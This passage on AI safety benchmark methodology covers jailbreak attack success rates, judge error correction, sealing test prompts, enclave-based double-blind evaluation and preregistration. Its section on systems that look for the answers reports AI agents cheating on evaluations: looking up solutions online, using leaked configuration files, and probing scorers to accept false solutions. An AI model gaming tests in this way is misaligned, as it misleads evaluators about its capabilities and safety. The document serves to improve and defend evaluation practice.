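Since r cannot exceed 1, the reduction is at most (1 − R) ÷ 10. If R were 40%, the model's rate could fall by at most 6 points, and only if the affected attack had succeeded on every prompt. If that attack had succeeded on 60% of prompts, the rate would fall by 2 points. If it had done worse than average, removing it would raise the model's rate. Maple and colleagues say that even the largest possible reduction would leave the model in the same grade band.

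The limit is correct, but it covers only the attack that Qwen helped generate. Qwen also helped choose configurations, which could have raised its rate under all eleven attacks. If each rate were 5 points too high, the average would be too, and removing one attack would not correct it. To measure that effect, the team would have to choose configurations again without Qwen.

The overlap also affects the finding about smaller models, because Qwen is one of only three in that group. Every 3 points by which Qwen's gap is overstated add 1 point to the group's average of about 21. The team already had the data to publish Qwen's rate with and without the affected attack, and the group's average with and without Qwen, which would have been more informative.

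Before collecting any responses for version 1.1, MLCommons plans to compare the list of candidate systems with a record of every model used in the attacks or the judge. It will match models by checkpoint, the saved set of trained parameters, because hosting companies may offer the same checkpoint under several names.

### Seed prompts chosen by their results

A jailbreak benchmark needs seed prompts that systems normally refuse, as MLCommons explained when it introduced version 0.5. If most systems already answer a prompt in its plain form, an attack has little left to achieve. A prompt that is not really hazardous is no better, since a helpful answer to it would do no harm. For version 1.0, the team looked for prompts between these extremes:

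1. They sent the roughly 12,000 public practice prompts to twelve systems and had the judge score the responses.
2. In each hazard category, they kept the prompts to which at least two systems had responded unsafely.
3. They ranked those prompts by the number of safe responses and took the top 75.
4. Two human reviewers picked 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear prompts that the attacks could easily rewrite.

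The responses from the first step cannot serve as the baseline, because the team used them to select the prompts. Suppose each of the twelve systems has a 5% chance of responding unsafely to each of 1,000 prompts. About 12% of the prompts, or 120, would get two or more unsafe responses and pass the second step. Those prompts would have an unsafe rate of at least 16.7% (two in twelve) in the screening, but only about 5% in a new run.

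Screening can also understate a prompt's unsafe rate. A prompt with a true unsafe rate of 30% may produce only two unsafe responses in the screening and so rank high. In a new run, its rate would probably rise. The screening therefore keeps the observed rate within a narrow range, whatever the true rates are.

The team avoided this problem by sending the selected prompts in plain form to the eight systems in the final panel. This new run produced the baseline of 11.08%. In the screening, the same prompts must have had an unsafe rate of at least 16.7%, because the team had rejected any prompt with fewer than two unsafe responses. The change of systems may explain part of the difference. But with the screening results as the baseline, the resilience gap would have been at most 2.0 points instead of 7.57.

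A new baseline run does not remove every effect of the screening. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses at random, 34% of prompts that never produce an unsafe response will get two or more flags across twelve systems. A new baseline run reveals these chance flags. But consistent judge errors will recur in that run, as they do on sealed prompts, so people should check the flagged responses before accepting a prompt.

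The 11.08% baseline is useful mainly for comparison with results on the same prompts under attack. The team chose prompts that most systems refuse but some answer, so the baseline does not estimate how often the eight models respond unsafely to hazardous requests in general.

### Calibrating the judge

Evaluators calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who have read the same responses. MLCommons used 859 labelled responses from 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and twelve systems. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40. Their agreement on the final verdict was high, at 0.88, so a single reviewer labelled each of the other 819.

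The chosen judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false alarms. They say both error rates were above their target and warn readers not to treat the published unsafe rates as precise estimates.

The team used the 859 responses to compare candidate judges, choose the final judge, clarify the labelling instructions and refine attack configurations. If the team measured the judge's error rates on the same responses, those rates are probably too low for new responses of the same kind, for the same reason that the best of several attack configurations looks stronger than it is. It is safer to choose the judge on one set of labelled responses and measure its errors on another. The two sets should contain different seed prompts, since responses to the same prompt can be nearly identical.

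### The published error rates cannot apply to the scored run

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), gives the relationship between the true rate and the rate a judge reports. Let θ be the true share of unsafe responses, m the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f the share of safe responses that it flags. Then:

observed unsafe rate = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

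With the error rates from the 859 labelled responses, m = 0.164 and f = 0.379, this becomes:

observed unsafe rate = 0.379 + 0.457θ

At its false-alarm rate on the labelled responses, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe. But in the scored run it flagged 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for attacked ones. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower in that run. This is an inference from the published figures, and Maple and colleagues do not draw it.

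The same formula limits the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge is more likely to flag an unsafe response than a safe one, the share of safe responses it flags cannot exceed the share of all responses it flags. So it wrongly flagged at most 18.65% of the safe responses to attacked prompts, less than half the published rate, and at most 11.08% of the safe responses to plain prompts.

Tuning on the labelled responses cannot explain the difference, because it would normally make the published error rates too low. More likely, the labelled responses were harder to judge. They came from different prompts and partly different attacks and systems. The scored responses may also have included more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues also found that the human labels varied more with the system that produced the response than with the person who labelled it.

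Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. Lee and colleagues recommend a standard correction, obtained by solving the formula for θ:

true unsafe rate = (observed unsafe rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

For attacked prompts, the published error rates give −42%, which is impossible. The next table keeps the miss rate at 16.4% and shows the result for lower false-alarm rates.

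| Share of safe responses flagged | True rate, plain prompts | True rate, attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| 15% | Impossible | 5.3% |

The gap between plain and attacked prompts is 9 to 10.3 points in every row, so the finding that attacks make responses less safe doesn't depend on the exact error rate. But it does depend on the judge being equally accurate on both kinds of response. If the judge flagged 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 15% of safe responses to attacked ones, the true rates of unsafe responses would be 7.7% and 5.3%, and the attacks would appear to make responses safer. Maple and colleagues say responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge, so it is plausible that the judge wrongly flags more of them.

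MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, which is intended to absorb part of the judge's error but does not remove the effect of false alarms. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 10% and 20%, and the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones. The reported rates will be about 17.4% and 24.7%, a ratio of 1.42 instead of 2. If the first model were the reference, this error would move the second from "Fair" to "Good", because the boundary between those grades is a ratio of 1.5.

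### Measuring judge error on the scored responses

Lee and colleagues show that their correction can work on new material if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly good or bad. An evaluator could then measure the error rates once and apply them to many systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined cases where that condition fails.

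Fiedler's main measure of a judge is Youden's J, which equals 1 − m − f. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags good and bad responses equally often has a J of 0. The MLCommons judge had a J of 0.457 on its labelled responses. When Fiedler used Gemma 4 31B to mark answers to biology questions, its J was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Using the same error rates for two models can make the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A low J increases this risk because the correction divides by J.

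Safety judges show similar problems. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could increase, by up to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance when the attacks, models or topics changed. The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, so the sample left out most easy refusals. Accuracy over a whole benchmark should be higher, but the study shows that a judge's agreement with humans on one set of responses is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

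The most direct solution is for reviewers to label random samples of responses from the scored run, with separate samples for each system and for plain and attacked prompts. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts. If 200 of the responses in a sample are safe and the judge flags 10% of them, the standard error of that false-positive rate is about 2 percentage points.

An evaluator can also use such a sample without calculating the error rates. Suppose the judge flags 18% of all responses from a system. In a random sample of those responses, it flags 20%, while reviewers find 12% unsafe. The sample suggests the judge's figure is 8 points too high, so the corrected rate is 10%. Fiedler tested PPI++, a refinement of this method that weights the adjustment to reduce random variation. In simulations, PPI++ remained fairly stable even when the judge was poor, but it needs labelled responses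 from every system.

Evaluators must not use these labels to change the judge. If they find a pattern of mistakes and rewrite the judge's instructions, the scored responses become development material. Evaluators can instead report the original and corrected rates together and save the improved judge for the next run.

### Which failures evaluators may repair

Evaluators also decide how to word the tested system's instructions, how long its answers may be and which tools it can use. In tests of dangerous abilities, they try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. If they put in too little effort, the model will look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

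METR, a research organisation formerly called ARC Evals, published example guidelines for elicitation in March 2024. Under these guidelines, evaluators first improve the model's performance on a development set, for instance with better tools or additional training, and then run it on a test set. The guidelines treat a failure differently depending on its cause.

| Cause of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
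|---|---|---|---|
| "Spurious": an easy, general fix exists | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| "Real": no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve the model or its tools | Count the failure |
| "Tradeoff": a fix for one task may hurt another | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or decide to patch it in both sets | Count the failure, unless the evaluators chose to patch it |

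Evaluators may stop work on the development set once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of failure, or if they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. An outside reviewer can then read the test run records and check whether the evaluators treated each failure according to the rules.

The guidelines also list signs of trouble. If the score is much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have overfitted their improvements to the development set. A test score that falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat runs suggests manipulation, because a developer may want its model to seem less capable than it is.

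When METR published these rules, it called them informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them. Its *autonomy evals guide* says the procedure may overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious, and may underestimate them if evaluators overlook easily fixed failures. METR does not appear to have published a later version of the rules.

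A jailbreak benchmark can borrow this approach, but it needs its own list of spurious failures. Under the guidelines, an ethical refusal is spurious because a little extra training could remove it and reveal the underlying ability. In a jailbreak benchmark, refusal is the behaviour evaluators want to measure. A crashed connection or a cut-off prompt is a spurious failure in both kinds of test.

Repeating only the unsuccessful attacks would also inflate an attack success rate. If an attack works 30% of the time and evaluators give each failure a second, independent attempt, the rate rises to 51%. They should instead define faults, such as an empty response or an error message, without reference to the judge's verdict, and repeat every request that produces one.

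### How much prompt tuning can change a score

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B and compared their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a pilot meant to improve testing methods. The tests measured general abilities, but the results apply to any evaluation in which evaluators choose the prompts.

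The institutes prompted the model differently on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British institute gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples to its basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent additional time refining detailed instructions for this test, and the model scored 82.7.

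The exercise doesn't show which change mattered most, because the institutes varied several things at once, or how much of the American advantage would remain on questions unrelated to the tuning. Luck probably explains little of that advantage. If the published margin of ±0.3 is a standard error, picking the best of twenty equally good prompts would add only about half a point. Most of the 9-point range therefore seems to reflect real differences in how well the prompts worked.

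On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three institutes' results initially differed by more than 5 points, with the Singaporean result at 89.9%. The cause was easier to find this time. The institutes shared their code and records and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's responses. After corrections, the Singaporean result was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

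METR's guidelines would treat these two cases differently. Even after the final run, evaluators can repair a program that fails to read correct answers, provided they recheck every response by the same rule. Improving the instructions is part of elicitation and belongs in the development stage. The institutes suggested reporting the spread of results across prompting strategies, which would show readers how much a single score depends on the evaluators' effort.

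### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker may succeed more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks do, because the attacker can try again after a failure. The MLCommons benchmark sends each attacked prompt only once.

Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell by 34.74 percentage points for one of Amazon's Nova models, so no single multiplier can turn a single-message score into an estimate of the risk from a persistent attacker. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but the decreases for some models make it less likely that Cisco designed the comparison only to produce alarming results.

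Evaluators can test adaptive attacks under the same rules as fixed ones. They cannot specify every prompt beforehand, so they specify which methods the search may use, what feedback it receives after each attempt, how many attempts it may make or how much money it may spend, and when it must stop. The result then applies to an attacker working within those limits.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models. FAR.AI was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those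 models above $14,200.

The equal budget makes this comparison fairer than tuning on one model and testing on the others. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same way would work. This bound doesn't apply to methods outside the search. The experts' contribution is harder to standardise, since another group might have done better with the same 500 attempts.

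Whether a search may use the scored prompts depends on the attacker it represents. Some attackers work on one request until they succeed or give up. To represent them, evaluators can search separately on each sealed prompt and report the share for which an attack succeeded within the budget. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reports results in this form. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the share of cases in which a model was compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures depend heavily on the limit of 15. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would be enough to produce the 94.3% figure.

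Other attackers want one method that they can reuse on many requests. In this case, evaluators should search on development prompts and then test the best attack once on sealed prompts. Otherwise, an attack may qualify by luck. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 5% chance of succeeding on at least 16 of 20 requests. Among several hundred such attacks, a dozen or more would exceed a 75% threshold.

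Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses at random, a system that responds safely to all 15 attempts still has a 54% chance of at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the measured success of an attack based on many attempts came from such false alarms. In an adaptive test, people should therefore read the response behind each reported success, or a random sample if there are too many to read.

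## Keeping the test set sealed

Fresh prompts protect a final score only if nobody can use them before the run. Evaluators must decide how to divide their prompts, whom to trust with them, how to send them to a system that another company controls, and when to stop using them. For most of these choices, greater secrecy either costs more or makes it harder for outsiders to check the result.

### Dividing the prompts

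MLCommons divides the AILuminate prompts into a practice set and an official set of about 12,000 each. Developers can use the practice prompts while building their systems, but the official prompts stay private. According to Ghosh and colleagues, anyone can download about a tenth of the practice set, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the test to check for overfitting.

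The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark nevertheless took its 264 seed prompts from the practice set. Maple and colleagues note that version 0.5 also used public prompts, and they intend to switch to the official set in future releases. Using practice prompts also spared MLCommons from exposing official ones to the twelve systems that screened the seeds. To keep the test private, MLCommons has instead not published which attacks it used, which seeds it paired them with, or the rewritten prompts.

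The attacked prompts are better protected than the plain seed prompts that serve as the baseline. If a developer trained a model to refuse the practice prompts, its unsafe rate on plain seeds might fall from 11% to 1% while its rate under attack stayed at 19%. The resilience gap, which is the difference between the two rates, would then grow from 8 to 18 percentage points, even though the model had become no less safe.

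*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, systems that can use tools such as email and web search. It has 44 validation tasks, 264 public test tasks and 132 private test tasks. Users may tune on the validation tasks but should save the public test tasks for a final evaluation. The researchers keep the private tasks for future tests and to check whether the public ones have leaked into training data.

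These 440 tasks are four versions of each of 110 harmful behaviours, with ten behaviours in each of 11 categories. The set sizes are consistent with putting one, six and three behaviours from each category into the three sets and keeping all four versions of a behaviour together. Evaluators should also keep versions together in any benchmark with reworded or translated prompts. If one version of a request is in the development set and another is in the sealed set, evaluators who tune on the first will have partly tuned on the second.

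A reserve set of questions is useful in case the test set leaks. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has 672 reserve questions that will replace its private test set if necessary. A replacement works best if the two sets are equally difficult. Evaluators can aim for this by drawing items at random within each category. For all 13 models in the *NitiBench+* comparison, the test set score was within 0.07 points of the full benchmark score.

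### Comparing public and private scores

A system trained on a benchmark's public items should score higher on those than on the private ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical advice, demonstrates this with two systems built to exploit the 30% of its cases that were released. One received the public cases and expert recommendations along with each question, and the other was a small model trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Accidental exposure to a few cases would be much harder to detect.

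Most measurements of the gap between public and private scores in ordinary use come from tests of ability. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, public and private scores for 47 model configurations correlated at about 0.97, and no model's score stood out as inflated. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, found gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The gaps centred on 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and averaged 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

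*MCP-Atlas* treats these differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of leakage. Almost every model did better on the public tasks, so those tasks may be easier. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points for a model that passes half the tasks, and an uneven split affects all the models. A gap much larger than other models' gaps is more suspicious. If most models do 5 points better on the public tasks and one does 15 points better, only the extra 10 points suggest exposure.

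A small private set can reveal only large gaps between a model's public and private scores. For a model that refuses 80% of the AgentHarm tasks, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points if all tasks are independent, and about 8.5 points if the four versions of a behaviour always get the same response. With two sets of 12,000 independent prompts and an unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error is only 0.3 points.

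Evaluators who let their prompts leak may never find out whether a model trained on them, even if they examine the model itself. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied existing detection methods to OLMo 2, which is known to have trained on parts of certain benchmarks. None of the methods could reliably distinguish those parts from the ones the model had not seen.

### Who may see the prompts

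Some people have to see the prompts to write, check and run them, so the practical aim is to keep that group small and record who is in it. MLCommons had suppliers write its reserve prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

Test material can also leak in less obvious ways. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes examples from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. In one contest, the organisers processed their files in order of the correct answers, so contestants could work out the answers from the timestamps. In another, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data.

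Sealed prompts can also leak through the judge. If the evaluators use a language model hosted by its owner as the judge, they send that company every sealed prompt together with the response. A company that also develops competing systems would receive the prompts even when the evaluators were testing somebody else's model. The evaluators can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on their own computers.

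### Testing a model on someone else's computers

Evaluators who test a commercial model usually reveal their prompts to its owner, but they can limit the exposure in several ways.

| Method | Who could still copy the prompts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | The model's owner | Evaluators cannot verify that the owner keeps no copy |
| Open-weight model on the evaluators' own computers | The evaluators | Excludes models whose weights are not public |
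| Secure enclave | Nobody outside the evaluation team, if the hardware and software work as intended | Needs the owner's cooperation and much preparation |

Under a no-logging contract, the owner promises not to store the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such arrangements have long kept outside prompts confidential. All three work for Google, one of the companies making these promises. Sculley and colleagues note that evaluators must trust the company not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the prompts to follow it without error. A contract may let evaluators sue over a breach, but only if they discover it.

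Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly to control data retention and partly because the terms of commercial services may forbid adversarial testing. They chose ten models from the catalogue of Together AI, a hosting company, and lost two when the catalogue changed. Evaluators who rent an open-weight model still show the prompts to the host, but not to the model's developer. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their private tasks on their own deployment in Microsoft's cloud, which did not share the prompts with the models' developers.

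Testing only open-weight models leaves out many widely used products. It may also leave out the filters a company places around its model, in which case the score is for a system its customers never use.

### Double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation designed so that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial system. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used a separate private set about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined supplied the software that connected the parties.

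The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. The encryption keys stay inside the hardware, so the computer's operator should not be able to read the contents. Each chip can also sign messages with a secret key, and its manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper about the pilot, gives the procedure in seven steps:

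1. The model's owner prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluators prepare their prompts and scoring code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests a signed hash of the enclave's software and compares it with the value it expects.
4. If their programs must fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts.
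5. They upload the real material through encrypted connections. Either party may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

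The owner and the evaluators therefore see each other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, but the owner doesn't see the prompts and the evaluators don't see the weights. In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and judged them itself. A response often reveals what was in the prompt, so giving the responses to Google would have undone much of the secrecy. The paper demonstrates the procedure but gives no safety score for the model.

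The signed hash gives both parties evidence of which software handled their material. They still had to trust several things:

- **The cloud operator and chip manufacturer.** The protection fails if they work together against a user. In the pilot, the cloud operator was Google, which also owned the model.
- **The verification service.** Google's services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software.
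- **The chips' internal software.** It is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it.
- **Part of the model's code.** Google could not remove all its proprietary functions, so the parties could not inspect or check everything against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Its source is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy, because the process requires private signing keys.

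The most serious weakness is that Google had several roles, even though it was the company that should not see the prompts. In theory, it could not have read the enclave's memory without a chip manufacturer's help, but it controlled part of the evidence for this. Using a different cloud company and an independent verification service would make the result more convincing.

The procedure also doesn't establish that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. An owner could upload a safer version, and evaluators who can't see the weights might not notice. They could look for differences by sending the same practice prompts to the enclave and to the commercial service.

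The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, but reaching legal agreements and reviewing code are a greater burden. A small team that plans to use 400 prompts only once will probably do better with a no-logging contract, provided it treats the prompts as exposed afterwards.

### Hash commitments

If nobody outside the team has seen the prompts, the team could secretly replace some of them after seeing the results. A hash commitment makes this detectable. Before the run, the team publishes a hash of the prompt file, a short fingerprint of its contents. When the team later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

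SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives "hello" a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" a hash beginning 185f8db3. Changing one letter produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same full hash. Suppose the team from the chatbot example publishes the hash of its 400 prompts on 1 March, runs the test on 10 March and releases the file in June. If the released file's hash matches the published one, readers know that the team had exactly this file on 1 March.

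The team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that outsiders cannot confirm guesses about its contents. If MLCommons had published a plain hash of each of its 264 seed prompts, a developer could have hashed all 12,000 practice prompts in about a second and identified the 264. Hashing each prompt separately with its own random string would still let the team reveal some prompts and keep the others secret.

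*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses a shortened hash for each of its profiles. Short hashes are convenient for spotting accidental changes but protect less well against fraud. Matching a hash of eight characters takes about 4 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make within hours.

Even a full hash shows only that the prompts are unchanged, not that they were kept secret. Copying a file does not alter it, so a team member could send the prompts to a developer and the hash would still match months later. The team could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal only the file that gave the most convenient result. Readers should therefore look for a single hash, published with the time-stamped protocol, and a record of who had access to the file.

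### Systems that look for the answers

An agent with internet access can break the seal during the test by looking up the answers online. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched records of its past evaluations for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges whose solutions are secret strings of text, GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges in three instances, and o3 did so in one. On 498 software repair tasks, o3 twice found a newer version of the program with the fault already fixed.

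CAISI also discovered that agents had found a solution that the evaluators had accidentally left in a configuration file. This kind of exposure, unlike a leak into training data, can affect a test written after the model's release. Human reviewers confirmed the successful cases, but the automated search may have missed others. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites a larger effect from the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%.

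In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, including by searching for solutions online. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff review the records by hand and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating affected its published results.

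Agents may target the scoring as well as the answers. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had spent days trying to learn how to make its scorer accept false solutions (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

In a test of dangerous abilities, a copied answer makes the system look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. A test of harmful behaviour usually has no answer to copy, but an agent that recognises the test may behave more cautiously than usual and so look safer than it is.

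CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cybersecurity tests to software installation and approved websites. It also recommends removing files that reveal solutions, preventing agents from editing the scoring files, stating the rules clearly and reviewing the records of each run. Asking a model about its own cheating is unreliable, because in AISI's experiments models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

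These precautions have drawbacks. An agent without internet access may perform worse than it would in real use. Reviewing the records with a hosted language model would also expose the sealed items to that model's owner.

### Retiring a test set

Sculley and colleagues propose that evaluators treat test items as leaked once anyone has put them online or sent them to a model over a network. They recommend testing many systems in parallel on new tasks, as Kaggle does in its competitions. They work or have worked for Kaggle, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their rule is still practical because evaluators can apply it without detecting a leak.

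Replacing the test set after each use would be expensive for safety benchmarks, which need people to write and check hazardous prompts. Evaluators could instead record which companies have received each prompt. If they send a set only to company A, other companies' models have no more exposure to it than before. But A's next model might have an advantage, so a set that is still suitable for testing company B's model on its own may no longer be fair for a ranking that includes A.

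Replacing a test set can change scores because the new prompts may be harder or easier. Evaluators can measure this effect by running both sets on the same systems, preferably open-weight models whose weights they have saved. If ten unchanged models have unsafe rates 3 points higher on the new prompts, a similar rise for a commercial model is probably weak evidence that it has become less safe.

### Checking a sealed result

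Outsiders cannot rerun a sealed test or see whether its prompts were ambiguous or its judge made obvious mistakes. When users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench found that agents could see future versions of the software, they could check the published logs for its effect on the leaderboard. If the logs had been sealed, they would have had to rely on the organisers.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues also warn about conflicts of interest when a company runs a private benchmark and sells access or advice to the developers it tests. They conclude that a benchmark's content should be private, including its questions, answers and scoring thresholds, but its design should be public, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. One of their examples is the SAT, an American university admissions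 test whose organisers keep live questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

The proposal is sensible for the prompts, but hiding the scoring thresholds would make a safety score hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues found that success rates depend heavily on the scoring method. MLCommons publishes its scoring scale, its rules for calling a response unsafe and its judge's error rates, but withholds the judge's component models and instructions, partly to prevent developers from optimising against them.

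Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which secrecy discourages people from gaming a test. They acknowledge that this result depends on the models' assumptions. Openness can be better if people respond to a known test by really improving, and AI developers may partly improve and partly game the test.

Evaluators can let outsiders check part of the test by releasing a sample of prompts, responses and verdicts. Outsiders should choose the sample at random after the run, so that the team cannot show only its best prompts. If 40 of 400 prompts are defective, a random sample of 40 has about a 1% chance of missing them all. With a separate hash for each prompt, outsiders can also confirm that the team has not altered the sample. The released prompts are no longer sealed, so the team will have to replace them.

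Auditors can examine the rest under confidentiality agreements. MLCommons keeps the full records of its jailbreak benchmark for authorised reviewers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack software. An audit by an organisation independent of MLCommons would be more convincing. Independent researchers can also follow the published design with their own prompts. Sculley and colleagues prefer this kind of repetition to rerunning a fixed test that developers may already have seen.

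Evaluators can release everything once a test set is out of use, as Cruz and Aji propose for their examination. Outsiders can then check every prompt and verdict, but perhaps only after companies or regulators have acted on the score. Working jailbreak prompts may remain dangerous after the set is retired, because nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model. For those prompts, evaluators may have to rely on auditors indefinitely.

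## Fixing the protocol before the final run

Sealing the prompts stops evaluators from tuning an attack to them, but it doesn't settle how they will score the responses. In the chatbot example, the judge marked 104 of 400 sealed responses unsafe, an attack success rate of 26%. Suppose it had also marked 16 responses as borderline. If the team counts those as unsafe, the rate is 30%. If the team instead drops the 40 privacy prompts as ambiguous, along with their 22 unsafe verdicts, the rate is 23%. The team could defend any of these rates, and it can choose one after seeing all three.

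Choosing which comparisons to report after seeing the results can also mislead readers. If two chatbots are equally safe and the team compares them in ten hazard categories, testing each at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If the team reported only that category, it would be presenting a chance result as a real difference.

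Evaluators can rule out such choices by preregistering the final run. Before it starts, they write down what they will test and how they will score and analyse the results, then deposit this plan in a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which time-stamps it. The plan can stay private until the results are published, and readers can then compare it with the report.

### Cheap runs and many choices

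Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI systems should preregister their plans, as many psychologists now do. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want, covering the model and its settings, the tools and memory around it, the prompt, the tasks, the handling of responses, the statistical analysis and the report. Some are easy to overlook, such as allowing more reasoning in one condition than in another, or retrying failed requests only when a retry helps the researchers' hypothesis.

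A group of economists had argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because experiments on AI agents are cheap and flexible enough for a researcher to try hundreds of versions and report one. Experiments with people are expensive, which limits how many versions a researcher can try. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to choose. Much of this argument also applies to a jailbreak benchmark, because its prompts are fixed but its builders choose the attacks, the judge and the definition of an unsafe response.

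To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

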